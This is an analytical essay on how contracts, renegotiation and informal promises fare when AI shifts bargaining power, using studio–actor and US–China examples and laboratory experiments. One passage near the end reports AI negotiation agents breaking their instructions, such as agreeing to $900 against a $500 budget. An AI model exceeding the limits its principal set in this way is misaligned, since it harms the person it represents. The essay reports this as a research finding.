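**Decision rights** help as long as the other side needs what they cover. If the tycoon could put his machine on another yacht, the chef's ownership would be worth nothing. Actors who control their own recordings are in a similar position if studios can train good synthetic performers on other material. Giving a right to one side also takes it from the other. Grossman and Hart find that this does little harm when the losing side hardly cares about the decision. But studios care a great deal about AI, and an actors' veto over all uses of it might deter them from developing effects that would make human performances more valuable.

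The parties can also design the renegotiation in advance. Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, show that a contract can usually produce efficient investment if it controls what happens when talks break down and which side has all the bargaining power. For a declining party, the first matters much more, because bargaining power is worth nothing once there is no gain left to share. In the invented season of shows, the actors' share falls from $50 million to $30 million when the studio's fallback rises from $20 million to $60 million. If the actors could then make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, they would capture the whole remaining gain of $20 million and end up with $40 million.

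A contract can change the fallbacks by setting a rule for what happens when talks fail. Aghion and colleagues suggest clauses that require the parties to carry out the original deal, and penalties for delay, such as a deposit that the payer gets back without interest. To protect the actors fully at an interest rate of 5%, the studio would have to deposit $800 million. It would then lose $40 million a year in interest, the amount by which its fallback has risen. The obligation would also have to continue after the contract expires, when the actors need it most.

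**Indexed payments** rise or fall with some agreed measure. Tying them directly to the studio's ability to do without actors is difficult, because nobody observes that ability while the two sides keep making deals, and benchmark scores are a poor substitute. A royalty on what the studio actually earns without actors would be simpler. Suppose the actors receive half of those earnings above $20 million a season. With a fallback of $60 million, the studio would keep $40 million, and the actors would also have $40 million, including $20 million from their other work. A deal adds $20 million, so each side gets $50 million, as it did before AI improved. The royalty restores this split because it lowers the studio's fallback and raises the actors' by the same amount. But it does so only if it remains payable when there is no contract, and if the studio can't avoid it by moving production to a company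 that never signed.

A **reopener** lets a party bargain again on a named subject before the term ends. It can hurt the party whose bargaining power is falling. If the studio could reopen the contract when its fallback had reached $40 million, the actors would drop from $50 million to $40 million at once instead of keeping their old terms until expiry. The actors should want a reopener that only they can use, because they could decline to use it while their leverage was falling and use it if AI unexpectedly made their performances more valuable.

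A **trigger clause** changes the parties' rights when a stated event occurs, so the party whose bargaining power is falling can secure the change while it still has leverage. The clause's value depends on how well the event is defined. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, made some of their rights depend on AGI. Even a numerical trigger can be ambiguous. If a contract had set the trigger at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have missed it on the standard setup and passed it easily with the adapter that preserves its earlier reasoning. The drafters would have had to specify the test, the software around the model, and who runs the test, since a company that loses money when the trigger is met has little reason to look for the best setup.

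Arbitration can protect a party whose bargaining power is falling until the contract expires, but the arbitrator may have to interpret vague terms such as "significant additional value". The actors would do better if the studios had to prove the added value than if the union had to prove its absence.

### Why informal promises weaken

Many promises that no court could enforce survive because both sides expect to go on dealing with each other. Baker and colleagues model these self-enforcing agreements. If one side breaks a promise, the other never trusts it again, and from then on they have only whatever arrangement they can manage without trust. The promise holds if

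temptation to break it ≤ (S − F) / r

where S is what the two sides earn together each period while they cooperate, F is what they would earn together after a breach, and r is the interest rate. Temptation here means the most that the two sides together could gain at once by breaking their promises.

Suppose that in the season-of-shows example the interest rate is 10% per season, and the studio has informally promised to keep hiring human extras. It could gain $90 million at once by breaking its word, but we assume for simplicity that a breach would end all cooperation between the two sides. At first they earn $100 million a season together and would earn $40 million apart, so future cooperation is worth 60 / 0.1 = $600 million and the studio keeps its promise. When the studio's fallback reaches $60 million, the two sides would earn $80 million apart, so cooperation is worth $200 million,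 which is still enough. When its fallback reaches $75 million, they would earn $95 million apart, and cooperation is worth only $50 million. The studio then breaks its promise, although both sides would still be better off if they could rely on it.

The studio can break its promise much earlier if it expects to replace the actors. Suppose its fallback is still $20 million, but each season there is a 40% chance that it will permanently stop needing actors before the next one. Cooperation is then worth 60 × 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.4) = $72 million, down from $600 million, and the studio breaks its promise even though it still needs the actors as much as before. If both sides knew which season would be the last, the promise could fail even sooner. The studio would have no reason to keep it in the final season, so the actors could not punish a breach in the previous season by withdrawing their trust.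 The studio would then have no reason to keep its promise in that season either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

Baker and colleagues also find that a mediocre alternative can rule out a better informal arrangement, because a party with something to fall back on loses less by cheating. AI can therefore undermine agreements that depend on goodwill once it becomes a tolerable substitute for human work. Outsiders can help sustain these agreements if they would punish a breach. A studio that cheats actors may lose the trust of writers and directors, whom it might need for longer than it needs actors.

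### Whether a cleverer contract could solve the problem

Maskin and Tirole argue that a contract can be efficient even when the parties cannot foresee every situation. The parties ultimately care about payoffs, so they need to know only which payoffs are possible and how likely each one is. They can write the contract in terms of those payoffs, then fill in the physical details when the technology arrives. A studio and a union could agree on how to divide the gains from any new use of AI without knowing what the use would be.

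Maskin and Tirole use a system of challenges to stop the parties from lying about the payoffs. One side reports what the new use is worth to each side, and the other may challenge the report. The contract then offers two options, and the choice between them reveals whether the report was true. In one version, a challenged party pays a fine, and a challenger who turns out to be wrong pays twice as much to an outsider. With suitable fines, both sides do best by telling the truth.

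Renegotiation can undo this arrangement, because two parties about to pay an outsider a fine would rather cancel it and share the money. Maskin and Tirole propose a solution for parties who dislike risk. The losing challenger owes the other side a random sum, which can be a gamble the challenger badly wants to avoid even though it is worth nothing on balance to the recipient. They argue that people rational enough to foresee hold-up, as the models assume, should also be rational enough to contract around it, though they don't recommend such contracts for everyday use.

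This is a strong objection to the standard models but a weaker one to worries about AI, because it assumes the parties can put odds on their future payoffs. It is doubtful whether anyone can do that for film work in 2030. *Unforeseen Contingencies* presents a model in which the parties can calculate their expected payoffs but still can't write a contract close to the best one, because it depends on too many fine details for any finite description to capture. Even an efficient contract might leave the party with falling bargaining power with very little once it expired.

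Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) answered Maskin and Tirole directly, with a model meant to put incomplete contracts on a rigorous footing. Their *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008) took a different approach. It argues that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to, and that people who get less than that do only what the contract strictly requires, which Hart and Moore call shading. An aggrieved actor might say the lines but refuse to help with a last-minute rewrite.

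In their simplest example, a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller can supply it at no cost. If they leave the price open, the buyer feels entitled to pay nothing and the seller feels entitled to 100. Whatever price they settle on, their grievances add up to 100. If each unit of grievance leads to 0.2 units of damage, they lose 20 in total. Fixing the price in advance avoids this loss but can prevent a worthwhile sale if costs or values change. The parties therefore have to weigh flexibility against resentment. Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, found the same trade-off in an experiment.

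Challenges and fines don't remove the resentment, because people compare what they got with every outcome the procedure allowed. A seller can resent a buyer for telling the truth when a lie would have raised the price. The phrase "significant additional value" can cause the same resentment, because actors can feel entitled to the narrowest reading and studios to the broadest. A fixed number of synthetic roles per film would cause less resentment, but it might forbid uses that both sides would welcome.

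Hart and Moore assume that the parties sign under fairly competitive conditions, so both can judge a reasonable price by the market. A single union facing an alliance of studios has no such market. Its members may instead look at what writers or video game performers obtained, and Hart and Moore accept that such comparisons can upset a contract, sometimes so badly that the parties do better to postpone signing one. Shading also requires a continuing relationship, so actors whom a studio has already replaced cannot punish it for bad treatment by withholding effort.

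## Theory: fixing terms early or renegotiating later

A declining party has a reason to want a long agreement, since it will be weaker in each later round of bargaining. But the rising party can also foresee this decline and will account for it in its offers. Whether a long agreement helps the declining party depends on what would happen without one.

### A four-year example

A union and a studio divide 100 a year for four years, and both value money in the fourth year as much as money today. The union's members have no other income. Without them, the studio would earn nothing in the first year, but AI would let it earn 20 in the second, 40 in the third and 60 in the fourth. If the two sides bargain again every year and split the gain from working together equally, the union gets 50, 40, 30 and 20, or 140 in all. The studio gets the other 260.

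The union proposes one four-year contract at a constant rate. If the alternative is a series of yearly deals, a studio that foresees the decline has no reason to pay more than 140 in total, so it offers about 35 a year. The contract makes the union's income secure but does not increase the total.

If the studio wrongly expected AI not to improve, it would sign for 50 a year and the union would end up 60 better off. A union that overestimated AI's progress would settle for less than 35. Long contracts favour the side that forecasts better, which may well be a studio that tests AI tools every week.

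The union might also get more by threatening to withhold its work for all four years unless it gets a good contract now. It could get half of the 400, which is 200 or 50 a year, only if the studio would earn nothing in that time without a deal. If AI kept improving during the dispute, the studio would earn 120 alone, a deal would add 280, and the union's half would again be 140. To get close to 200, the union would also have to threaten to stop the studio's fallback from growing, perhaps by withholding recordings that the studio needs to train its AI. The threat must also be credible, and members who could get 40 for the second year's work might not stay out for long.

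### What breach has to cost

| Year | Union's yearly deal | Four-year contract | Studio's gain from breaking the contract at the start of the year | Share of uses covered | Union's income with shrinking coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 35 | 0 | 100% | 35 |
| 2 | 40 | 35 | 15 | 75% | 36.25 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 20 | 50% | 32.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 25% | 23.75 |
| Total | 140 | 140 | | | 127.5 |

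At 35 a year, the union is in effect lending money to the studio. It gives up 15 in the first year and 5 in the second, and gets the 20 back over the last two. The studio is most tempted to break the contract at the start of the third year, when it has received the whole loan and repaid none of it. Going back to yearly deals would then save it 20, so the contract holds only if the studio expects to lose more than that through damages, lost trust or trouble with other partners.

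A contract that pays the union more needs stronger enforcement. If the union had won 50 a year, the studio could save 60 by breaking the contract at the start of the second year. Faster progress in AI also gives the studio more reason to break the contract, while increasing the union's need for it. If yearly deals would pay the union 50, 30, 10 and 0, the studio's gain from breaking even the 35-a-year contract rises to 65.

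The two sides can reduce this danger by changing the timing of the payments. A contract that pays 50, 40, 30 and 20 gives the union the same total, and the studio gains nothing by breaking it if AI improves as expected. If AI improves faster, the studio gains 50 by breaking it instead of 65. Union leaders might struggle to persuade members to vote for a contract that cuts their pay every year, but it is the safer choice if enforcement is weak.

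A studio may be able to avoid the contract's terms without breaking it. Suppose the contract covers all uses of AI in the first year but only 75%, 50% and 25% in later years, because studios keep finding uses that nobody had listed, and the union gets the yearly rate for the rest. The union then earns 127.5 in total, 12.5 less than it would have earned without a long contract. It loses because the contract's rate is below the yearly rate early on, when the contract covers most uses, and above it only later, when the contract covers fewer. To break even, the union would have needed a contract rate of 40 a year instead of 35.

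As coverage shrinks, the most the studio could gain from a breach falls from 20 to 6.25. The studio might therefore comply for the full four years while the contract protected less and less of the members' work, so perfect compliance would be weak evidence that the contract had protected that work well.

### The case for short terms

A long term also makes it harder for both sides to act on what they learn. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models two states that know how much an agreement will earn them in total but not how much each will get. In one example, they set up a research venture that will earn $25 billion. They invest equally because each expects half, but the new technology may turn out to suit one state's industry much better. If the agreement has a fixed term, they can correct this at renewal by having the luckier state invest more. States that dislike risk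 are more willing to sign when they can expect this correction.

In this model, renegotiation is more valuable when the parties are more uncertain about how the agreement will divide the gains. Noise makes it less valuable, because the parties cannot separate the agreement's effects from other influences on their results, such as a good harvest. When there is more noise, they should wait longer before renegotiating, or not plan to renegotiate at all. Koremenos later tested the role of uncertainty on a random sample of treaties in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005). AI agreements probably involve a lot of both uncertainty and noise. Nobody knows how a clause on synthetic performers will divide the gains, which favours a short term. But if actors' earnings fall, it may take years to tell whether AI or weak demand for new shows was the cause, which favours a longer term.

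Koremenos assumes that renegotiation restores the split the parties first intended, which requires their relative bargaining power to stay the same. She accepts that if power shifted towards the luckier state, renegotiation would correct less, and risk-averse states would choose it less often. A declining party can therefore do better by keeping a disappointing contract than by renegotiating it. Suppose the union finds after two years that a badly drafted clause has left its contract worth only 28 a year. Over the two remaining years the contract will bring 56, while yearly deals would bring 30 and then 20, or 50 in total. The union should keep any contract worth more than 25 a year.

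Gathering information also costs money. Harris and Holmstrom (1987), in *On the Duration of Agreements*, model a borrower and a lender who deal with each other indefinitely, and show that this cost can explain why people sign contracts that last several periods but not for ever. In an invented example, a full review of an AI agreement costs the two sides 8 in total, and outdated terms cost them nothing in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 6 in the fourth. Three-year contracts are then the cheapest, at about 4.7 a year, compared with 8 for yearly contracts and 5 for four-year ones. The best length falls to two years if the terms go out of date twice as fast, and rises to four if reviews cost twice as much.

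The calculation should include only losses both sides share, such as when an old clause forbids a technique both would welcome. Cutting the union's pay to what it could now demand would only move money from one side to the other.

Waiting has another benefit if AI might strengthen the union. Suppose there is an even chance that yearly deals would pay 50 every year, or 200 in all, and an even chance that they would pay 50, 30, 0 and 0, or 80 in all. The average is still 140, so the studio still offers 35 a year. If the union alone could reopen the contract after two years, it would get 170 in the good case and 140 in the bad one. A studio that expected this would cut the rate to 30, leaving the union with 160 or 120. The union can therefore keep the option to renegotiate, but only by giving up some of its protection in the bad case.

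### A longer future makes bargaining harder

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998), two states must agree on one of two deals and then keep it. Each holds out for the deal it prefers, and both go without the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. Once they have a deal, each could gain by cheating until the other notices. States that care more about the future have more to lose if cooperation breaks down, so their deal is easier to enforce. But they also have more to gain by holding out, because the winner will enjoy the better terms for longer.

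If neither side gives in at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

where x and y are the yearly values of the two deals to the state that prefers x, r is the rate at which the states discount the future, and c1 and c2 are their yearly costs of going without a deal. With x = 1, y = 0, costs of 5 each and a discount rate of 10%, the expected delay is one year. At a discount rate of 5%, it is two years.

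Fearon finds the same effect when cooperation can last only for a limited time. The shorter that time is, the sooner the states agree. In the four-year example, an extra 5 a year is worth 5 to the union under a one-year deal and 20 under a four-year deal, so the union can hold out much longer over the four-year deal and still gain. By the same reasoning, states should find a permanent AI treaty harder to agree on than a temporary one, even if both would prefer it to be permanent.

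A deadline that negotiators cannot move may help them reach agreement. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Deadlines that trade negotiators had set for themselves were largely useless.

States that expect a deal to collapse have little reason to fight over its terms, and Fearon points out that they may sign something vague for political reasons. A quick and friendly agreement on AI could therefore mean that nobody expects it to constrain them. Difficult talks that end in agreement are a better sign that the states expect the deal to hold.

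The result depends on there being only two possible deals. When states can propose any split and know each other's costs, standard models predict immediate agreement. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when costs are hidden. The model also keeps the cost of holding out constant, whereas AI reduces it for the rising party. In the version where each state knows only its own cost, the state with the lower cost holds out longer and gets the deal it prefers. A declining party that holds out too long for a lengthy contract may therefore lose its bargaining power before it can fix the terms. If the union in the example lost the whole first year to a dispute, it would forgo 50, and the studio would then need to offer only 30 a year for the remaining three years.

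### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

In the basic four-year example, both sides know who is losing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) instead considers what the US and China could agree on while neither knows which will build superintelligence first, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each could promise that, if it is first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a state to prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but once a state has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

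They make the same argument about politics within a country. Almost everyone in the US might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits on it.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a later essay from the same research group, Forethought, gives an example in which the winner of the race gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Each state values every tenfold increase equally, so it values an even chance of winning only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would gladly take 5,000 each instead. The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each state gets the least it would accept.

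| Leading state's chance of winning | Gain from a deal | Weaker state gets, if they split the gain equally |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,016 | about 3,010 |
| 95% | 3,688 | about 1,850 |
| 99% | 879 | about 440 |

If the odds are even today but will be 90 to 10 in a year, the gain from a deal falls from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever state gets ahead. Forethought proves that the expected gain can only shrink with time, provided both states learn from the same evidence and update their beliefs correctly. If they always split the gain equally, the weaker state does better by signing early and the leading state has some reason to wait. To persuade the leader to sign early, the weaker state can offer it a larger share of today's gain.

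All of the gain in this example comes from the states' dislike of risk. A government that valued the last unit as much as the first would gain nothing from sharing, unless the race itself was costly or dangerous. Leaders who want to dominate their rivals may well be less cautious about risk than the model assumes.

The argument also works on a smaller scale. In the case where the union's yearly deals would bring either 200 or 80, members with the same attitude to risk would accept a guaranteed 126, or about 31.6 a year. A studio with many other projects could offer 33 a year, and both sides would be better off. The long contract creates a gain here, unlike in the case where everyone could foresee the decline.

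A deal between states would be hard to enforce, because the winner in Forethought's example would have to hand over thousands of units to a state that could no longer hurt it. Forethought suggests that the two states could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by breaking the deal once, or could build AI systems that enforce the deal even against their owners. Nobody has tried either at this scale. Alternatively, the deal could cover only the next twenty years, but the states might race to be in the stronger position when it expired, which could destroy the deal early.

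Early deals are also risky for people who don't understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests letting people commit only a limited share of their future resources, perhaps 10%. A union could similarly license its members' recordings for one use at a time instead of selling all the rights.

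AI researchers are also a party whose bargaining power falls as AI improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers could refuse, as a group, to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The researchers would have to organise soon, because they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their research.

Some agreements may last only while neither side knows which of them the agreement favours. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models such a deal between two sides. Suppose the favoured side would earn 3 a year on average, the other would earn nothing, and each would earn 1 by leaving. Each side then stays as long as it sees at least a one-in-three chance of being the favoured one. The first payment reveals which side is favoured, and the other leaves. The paper compares this with the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body,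 which the United States disabled in 2019 after repeated rulings against its use of tariffs to protect its industries. It finds that slower rulings can be better overall if outsiders benefit while the agreement lasts.

Koremenos is more optimistic about learning because states in that model can change the division when they renegotiate. In Bowen and colleagues' model, a side that learns it is losing can only stay or leave. Regular tests of AI capability could therefore strengthen an agreement that has a procedure for adjusting its terms, but cause one without such a procedure to collapse.

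### Committing first

A party can try to force an early agreement by binding itself to a demand before the other side does. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how two AI agents might do this. The agents may be able to make commitments that people cannot, for instance by letting each other verify how they will respond to an offer. The model comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict involving AI.

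Before bargaining begins, each agent can commit to a procedure for making demands, choose whether to learn about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking more and developing better ways to commit. It can also commit partly, for example by promising never to accept less than half while leaving everything else open. Once each knows the other's full procedure, they bargain. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If one has committed to demanding 50% and the other 70%, there is no deal, and each does what it planned for that case, which may include fighting.

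People can make the same mistake. Suppose the union's members vote to bind their leaders to accept no less than 200 over four years, while the studio has promised its investors to pay no more than 140. They are only 60 apart, but if neither can back down, the union gets nothing and the studio gets the 120 it can earn alone, which together is 280 less than they would share under a deal.

Committing can still be a reasonable gamble. If the studio has not yet bound itself, it would rather pay 200 than fall back on 120. The union therefore gets 200 if it commits first and nothing if the studio has already committed, compared with 140 if it doesn't commit. It should gamble if it thinks the chance of a clash is below 30%. The studio can reason the same way, so both may commit at once, each believing that the other probably hasn't.

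A conditional commitment reduces this risk. The union could insist on 200 unless the studio has already committed, in which case both would accept a mediator's figure. But this gives the studio a reason to commit first, since it would no longer fear a complete breakdown. DiGiovanni notes that an agent might therefore refuse to learn about the other's commitments, to show that those commitments cannot influence it. This is dangerous if both agents refuse.

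Falling leverage probably makes clashing commitments more likely. A declining party loses strength while it prepares, so it has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it understands the other side's position. The rising party can usually take longer to prepare. DiGiovanni's model describes the choices but doesn't estimate how often commitments would clash. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information, neither of which is true of most negotiations between people.

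### Conditions that favour each choice

A declining party has the strongest case for fixing terms early when someone else will enforce them after it loses its leverage. The enforcer could be a court, an arbitrator, or partners the rising party will still need. If the deal holds only because the two sides need each other, as is often the case between rival states, agreeing to a long duration adds little. Terms that adjust as each side's leverage changes are then more likely to survive. Even those can fail if power shifts so far in one period that the declining party would rather fight now.

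Fixing terms early also makes sense when a bad outcome would ruin the declining party, when nobody yet knows who will gain, or when the other side has underestimated the technology. A shorter agreement is better if the contract will soon fail to cover new uses, or if the declining party has good reason to expect its position to improve. A union that expects a law on synthetic performers next year might accept a poor one-year deal and bargain again after the law passes.

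The parties can fix different terms for different lengths of time. Payment for synthetic performances and the rules that apply after expiry affect the union's later bargaining power, so it should try to fix those for as long as it can. Lists of permitted uses go out of date quickly, and both sides may gain from reviewing them every year. Reopeners and trigger clauses can start such reviews, but the old list should stay in force if the parties can't agree on a new one.

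## Experiments: how people and AI agents bargain when power shifts

The shifting-power model predicts that a declining party will sometimes refuse every offer the rising party can make. Experimenters can test this in a laboratory because they set each side's chance of winning and can change one condition at a time. People refuse more often when the model predicts refusal, but the effect is much smaller than predicted, and many also refuse offers that the model predicts they will accept.

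### Do people refuse when they expect to be weaker later?

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley had 72 students play the shifting-power game for money. In each pair, one student proposed how to split $1 and the other accepted or refused. A refusal cost both students 20 cents and led to a lottery, whose winner took the whole dollar in that round and any later ones. The student who received the offer had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round, but only a 30% chance from the second round on.

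All the pairs faced the same fall in power, but Tingley set the chance that the game would continue after each round at 70% for half of the students and 30% for the rest. At 70%, the student losing power should reject any first offer, because refusing at once is worth about $2.13 on average, while accepting the entire first dollar and then bargaining from weakness is worth about $1.56. At 30%, that student should accept any first offer of 73 cents or more.

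After some practice, students with the longer expected future refused 63% of first offers, compared with 51% among the others. Chance could plausibly explain that gap (p = 0.08). The gap was much clearer for offers of at least 70 cents, where the refusal rates were 61% and 35%. In the first half of the experiment, the two groups had refused first offers about equally often, so the students seem to have needed experience to see how much they would lose later. Negotiators who face such a decline only once may behave more like the students did in that first half. The experiment had no group whose power stayed the same, so we can't tell how often students would have refused without a decline.

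In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran a more direct test with 470 students in Nanjing. Each game had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player made the offers, and the declining player accepted or fought. A fight cost each player 5 tokens, gave the winner all 20 and cancelled any earlier deal. The declining player's chance of winning fell from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second.

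Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player, one more than the rising player could offer at that point. In another version, the declining player started at 70%, which made fighting worth 9 tokens, so a large enough offer should have prevented it. The other versions changed one feature of the 80% game.

| Version of the game | Theory predicts | Declining players who fought in stage 1 | Rising player earned (tokens) | Declining player earned (tokens) |
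|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 80% | Fight | 57% | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| Starts at 70% | Deal | 41% | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Second offer is binding | Deal | 44% | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| Players can chat first | Fight | 29% | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| Same partner for 20 rounds | Fight | 37% | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Deal | 27% | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Fighting costs 1 token | Fight | 72% | 4.8 | 13.7 |

The theory predicts that everyone will fight in the 80% game and nobody will in the 70% game, but 57% fought in the 80% game and 41% in the 70% game. Even when the rising player offered all 10 tokens, 47% fought in the 80% game and 25% in the 70% game. Those who accepted in the 80% game may have preferred a sure 10 tokens to a gamble that would bring them 15 or lose them 5. On average, the gamble would have earned them one token more than accepting, worth about three US cents.

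Comparing these two games doesn't isolate the effect of losing power, because the declining player also starts out stronger in one (80%) than in the other (70%). But declining players had good reason to expect little in the second stage, because rising players who reached it in the 80% game offered an average of about half a token out of 10.

The cost of fighting had the largest effect. When it rose to 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10, only 8% of declining players fought. This supports the prediction that a deal becomes easier when a fight would destroy more. Declining players still tended to refuse smaller offers, even though 7 tokens should have been enough. Rising players learned to offer 10.

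### Does an earlier promise restrain the stronger side?

In the first stage, each rising player also announced a plan for the second. When players were free to change their plans, the announcements had no detectable effect on fighting. When the computer carried out the plans automatically, fighting fell from 57% to 44%. Because this did not change either side's chances of winning, it is the cleanest evidence that a commitment problem caused some of the fights.

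A binding promise didn't help if it was too small. Declining players fought 32% of the time when the two offers added up to at least 11 tokens, and 60% when they added up to less. Rising players promised too little in 42% of cases. Fear of later exploitation cannot explain why declining players refused about a third of sufficient offers, because the computer would have enforced them.

In theory, the rising player should gain from being able to bind itself. In the 80% game, it should go from losing 1 token to earning 9, while the declining player should earn 11 either way. In the experiment, however, declining players earned 1.6 tokens more when rising players could bind themselves, and rising players were no better off. If real negotiators behave similarly, a studio may see little benefit in letting an arbitrator enforce its promises about AI, and the union may have to give something up to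 get arbitration.

Binding terms can also block worthwhile trades when conditions change, as in Hart, Fehr and Zehnder's experiment. Abbink and colleagues kept the amount to be divided constant, so their game leaves out that harm.

Talking helped more than binding promises did, although players could not enforce what they agreed to in conversation. Two minutes of free conversation before each game cut fighting to 29%. Pairs often settled on an equal division, either by giving the declining player all 10 tokens in the first stage or by splitting each stage 5–5. Splitting each stage required trust, because the rising player could keep everything in the second. Declining players refused an offer of 5 tokens 66% of the time without conversation and 31% of the time with it.

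Playing with the same partner for 20 rounds reduced fighting to 37%. But the declining player's chance of winning reset to 80% at the start of every round, so it could punish a partner who had treated it badly. Actors who lose leverage to AI may never get it back, so the result probably overstates how much a long relationship would protect them.

Better information may help bargainers less than conversation does. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) reports laboratory experiments in which the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. Private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This fits Powell's argument that better information doesn't remove a commitment problem.

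### Conflict when neither side is declining

People may also fight to escape the cost of staying ready to fight. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested this with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two equally strong players could split a prize of 100 points or fight, in which case the computer picked a winner at random. While they kept splitting, each paid 30 points a round to maintain their position. A fight destroyed 30 points of that round's prize, but the winner then received 100 points in every later round and no longer paid the fee, while the loser got nothing more.

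| Chance of another round | Each player's average payoff from splitting | Each player's average payoff from a contest | Players who chose a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% |

Students chose a contest much more often when it paid better on average, but how much better it paid hardly affected their choice. Either player could start a contest alone, so 92% of pairs ended up in one when the chance of another round was 75%. For rival states, this suggests that a treaty that leaves both sides spending heavily on an AI race could break down even if neither is falling behind. Limiting that spending would weaken the reason to fight. But in the experiment, winning removed the rival permanently, which a state could rarely count on.

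In both this experiment and Tingley's, people fought more when the future mattered more. Expected growth may instead reduce conflict. In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) had players decide whether to challenge a rival under declining, constant or growing economic prospects. Conflict was most common when prospects were declining and least common when they were growing. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the psychological burden of conflict and to reciprocity, the tendency to return good or bad treatment. If AI makes an industry grow, its workers might accept losing bargaining power more peacefully than they would in a shrinking industry.

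### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

In the experiments by Tingley and by Abbink and colleagues, players knew exactly how far power would shift and when. Actors have to guess how soon studios could do without them, and they may disagree about it. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a decline they know about, but they provide little evidence about whether a real union would notice one in time.

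The stakes were also small. Students in Nanjing earned about $10 for an hour, and none of them had to answer to members, voters or shareholders. No unions, states or firms took part in any of these experiments. Tingley argues that experienced negotiators might reach the predicted behaviour sooner than students, and sees no clear reason they would respond in the opposite direction. That is plausible, but it supports only the direction of the effects, not their size, so the 57% refusal rate in a token game can't be used to estimate how often actors would strike.

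### AI agents as negotiators

AI agents now negotiate on behalf of buyers and sellers, so a gap in AI capability can affect the bargaining. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes a study called *The Automated but Risky Game*, in which AI agents haggled over retail prices. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable. Sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. Agents also broke their instructions. One had a budget of $500 for an iPhone that usually cost about $1,000, but agreed to pay $900.

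These models are more than a year old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The agents also negotiated with each other, which makes it hard to tell whether one did well through its own skill or because of its opponent's mistakes. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with TERMS-Bench, a test in which every agent faces the same simulated opponents. Each opponent follows fixed rules and has a price limit, a level of urgency and a bargaining style. The researchers know all three, but the agent has to infer them from offers and messages.

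Thirteen agents went through the same 1,800 negotiations. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the gain they captured and how well they judged the opponent's position. In the house sale from Muthoo's example, both sides could accept any price between £50,000 and £70,000. An agent selling the house that correctly judged the buyer's limit could push for £69,000, while one that misjudged it might settle for £55,000. Both sales would count as successes if the test only recorded whether the house was sold.

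Some TERMS-Bench negotiations test how agents adapt to time pressure. The simulator draws a new level of urgency for the opponent in each negotiation, so these cases test whether an agent can recognise the other side's weakness, but not whether it would lock in terms early because its own leverage was about to fall.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studied unequal leverage and binding promises together. Two AI agents each had to cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for every move. One agent started with red chips and the other with blue, and each also had two neutral chips. On 40 of the 80 boards, one agent could reach its goal alone and score 70 points, while the other would score nothing without help.

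The agents could trade chips or promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they could break those promises. In other versions, they negotiated a contract before moving. One type of contract transferred the chips automatically and gave an agent zero points if it ran out of the chips it owed. Another let an agent promise its partner up to 20 of its final points, so the dependent agent could pay for help out of what it later earned.

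Across six models, agents did poorly on the unequal boards, and contracts could improve joint results beyond what ordinary trading achieved. This is encouraging for a weaker party that can get a contract enforced. But Wyse and colleagues always paired a model with a copy of itself, so the stronger agent had a better position but was no more skilled. The agents also knew the whole board from the start, whereas a contract about AI has to cover uses nobody has imagined yet.

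### When the side with better AI also negotiates better

Besides improving the rising party's fallback, better AI may help it win a larger share of the gain from a deal. Suppose a better negotiating agent raised the studio's share of the gain from half to three quarters in the season-of-shows example. With the original fallbacks, the actors would get $35 million instead of $50 million. Once the studio's fallback has risen to $60 million, the same increase in its share would cost the actors only $5 million, because the gain from a deal is smaller.

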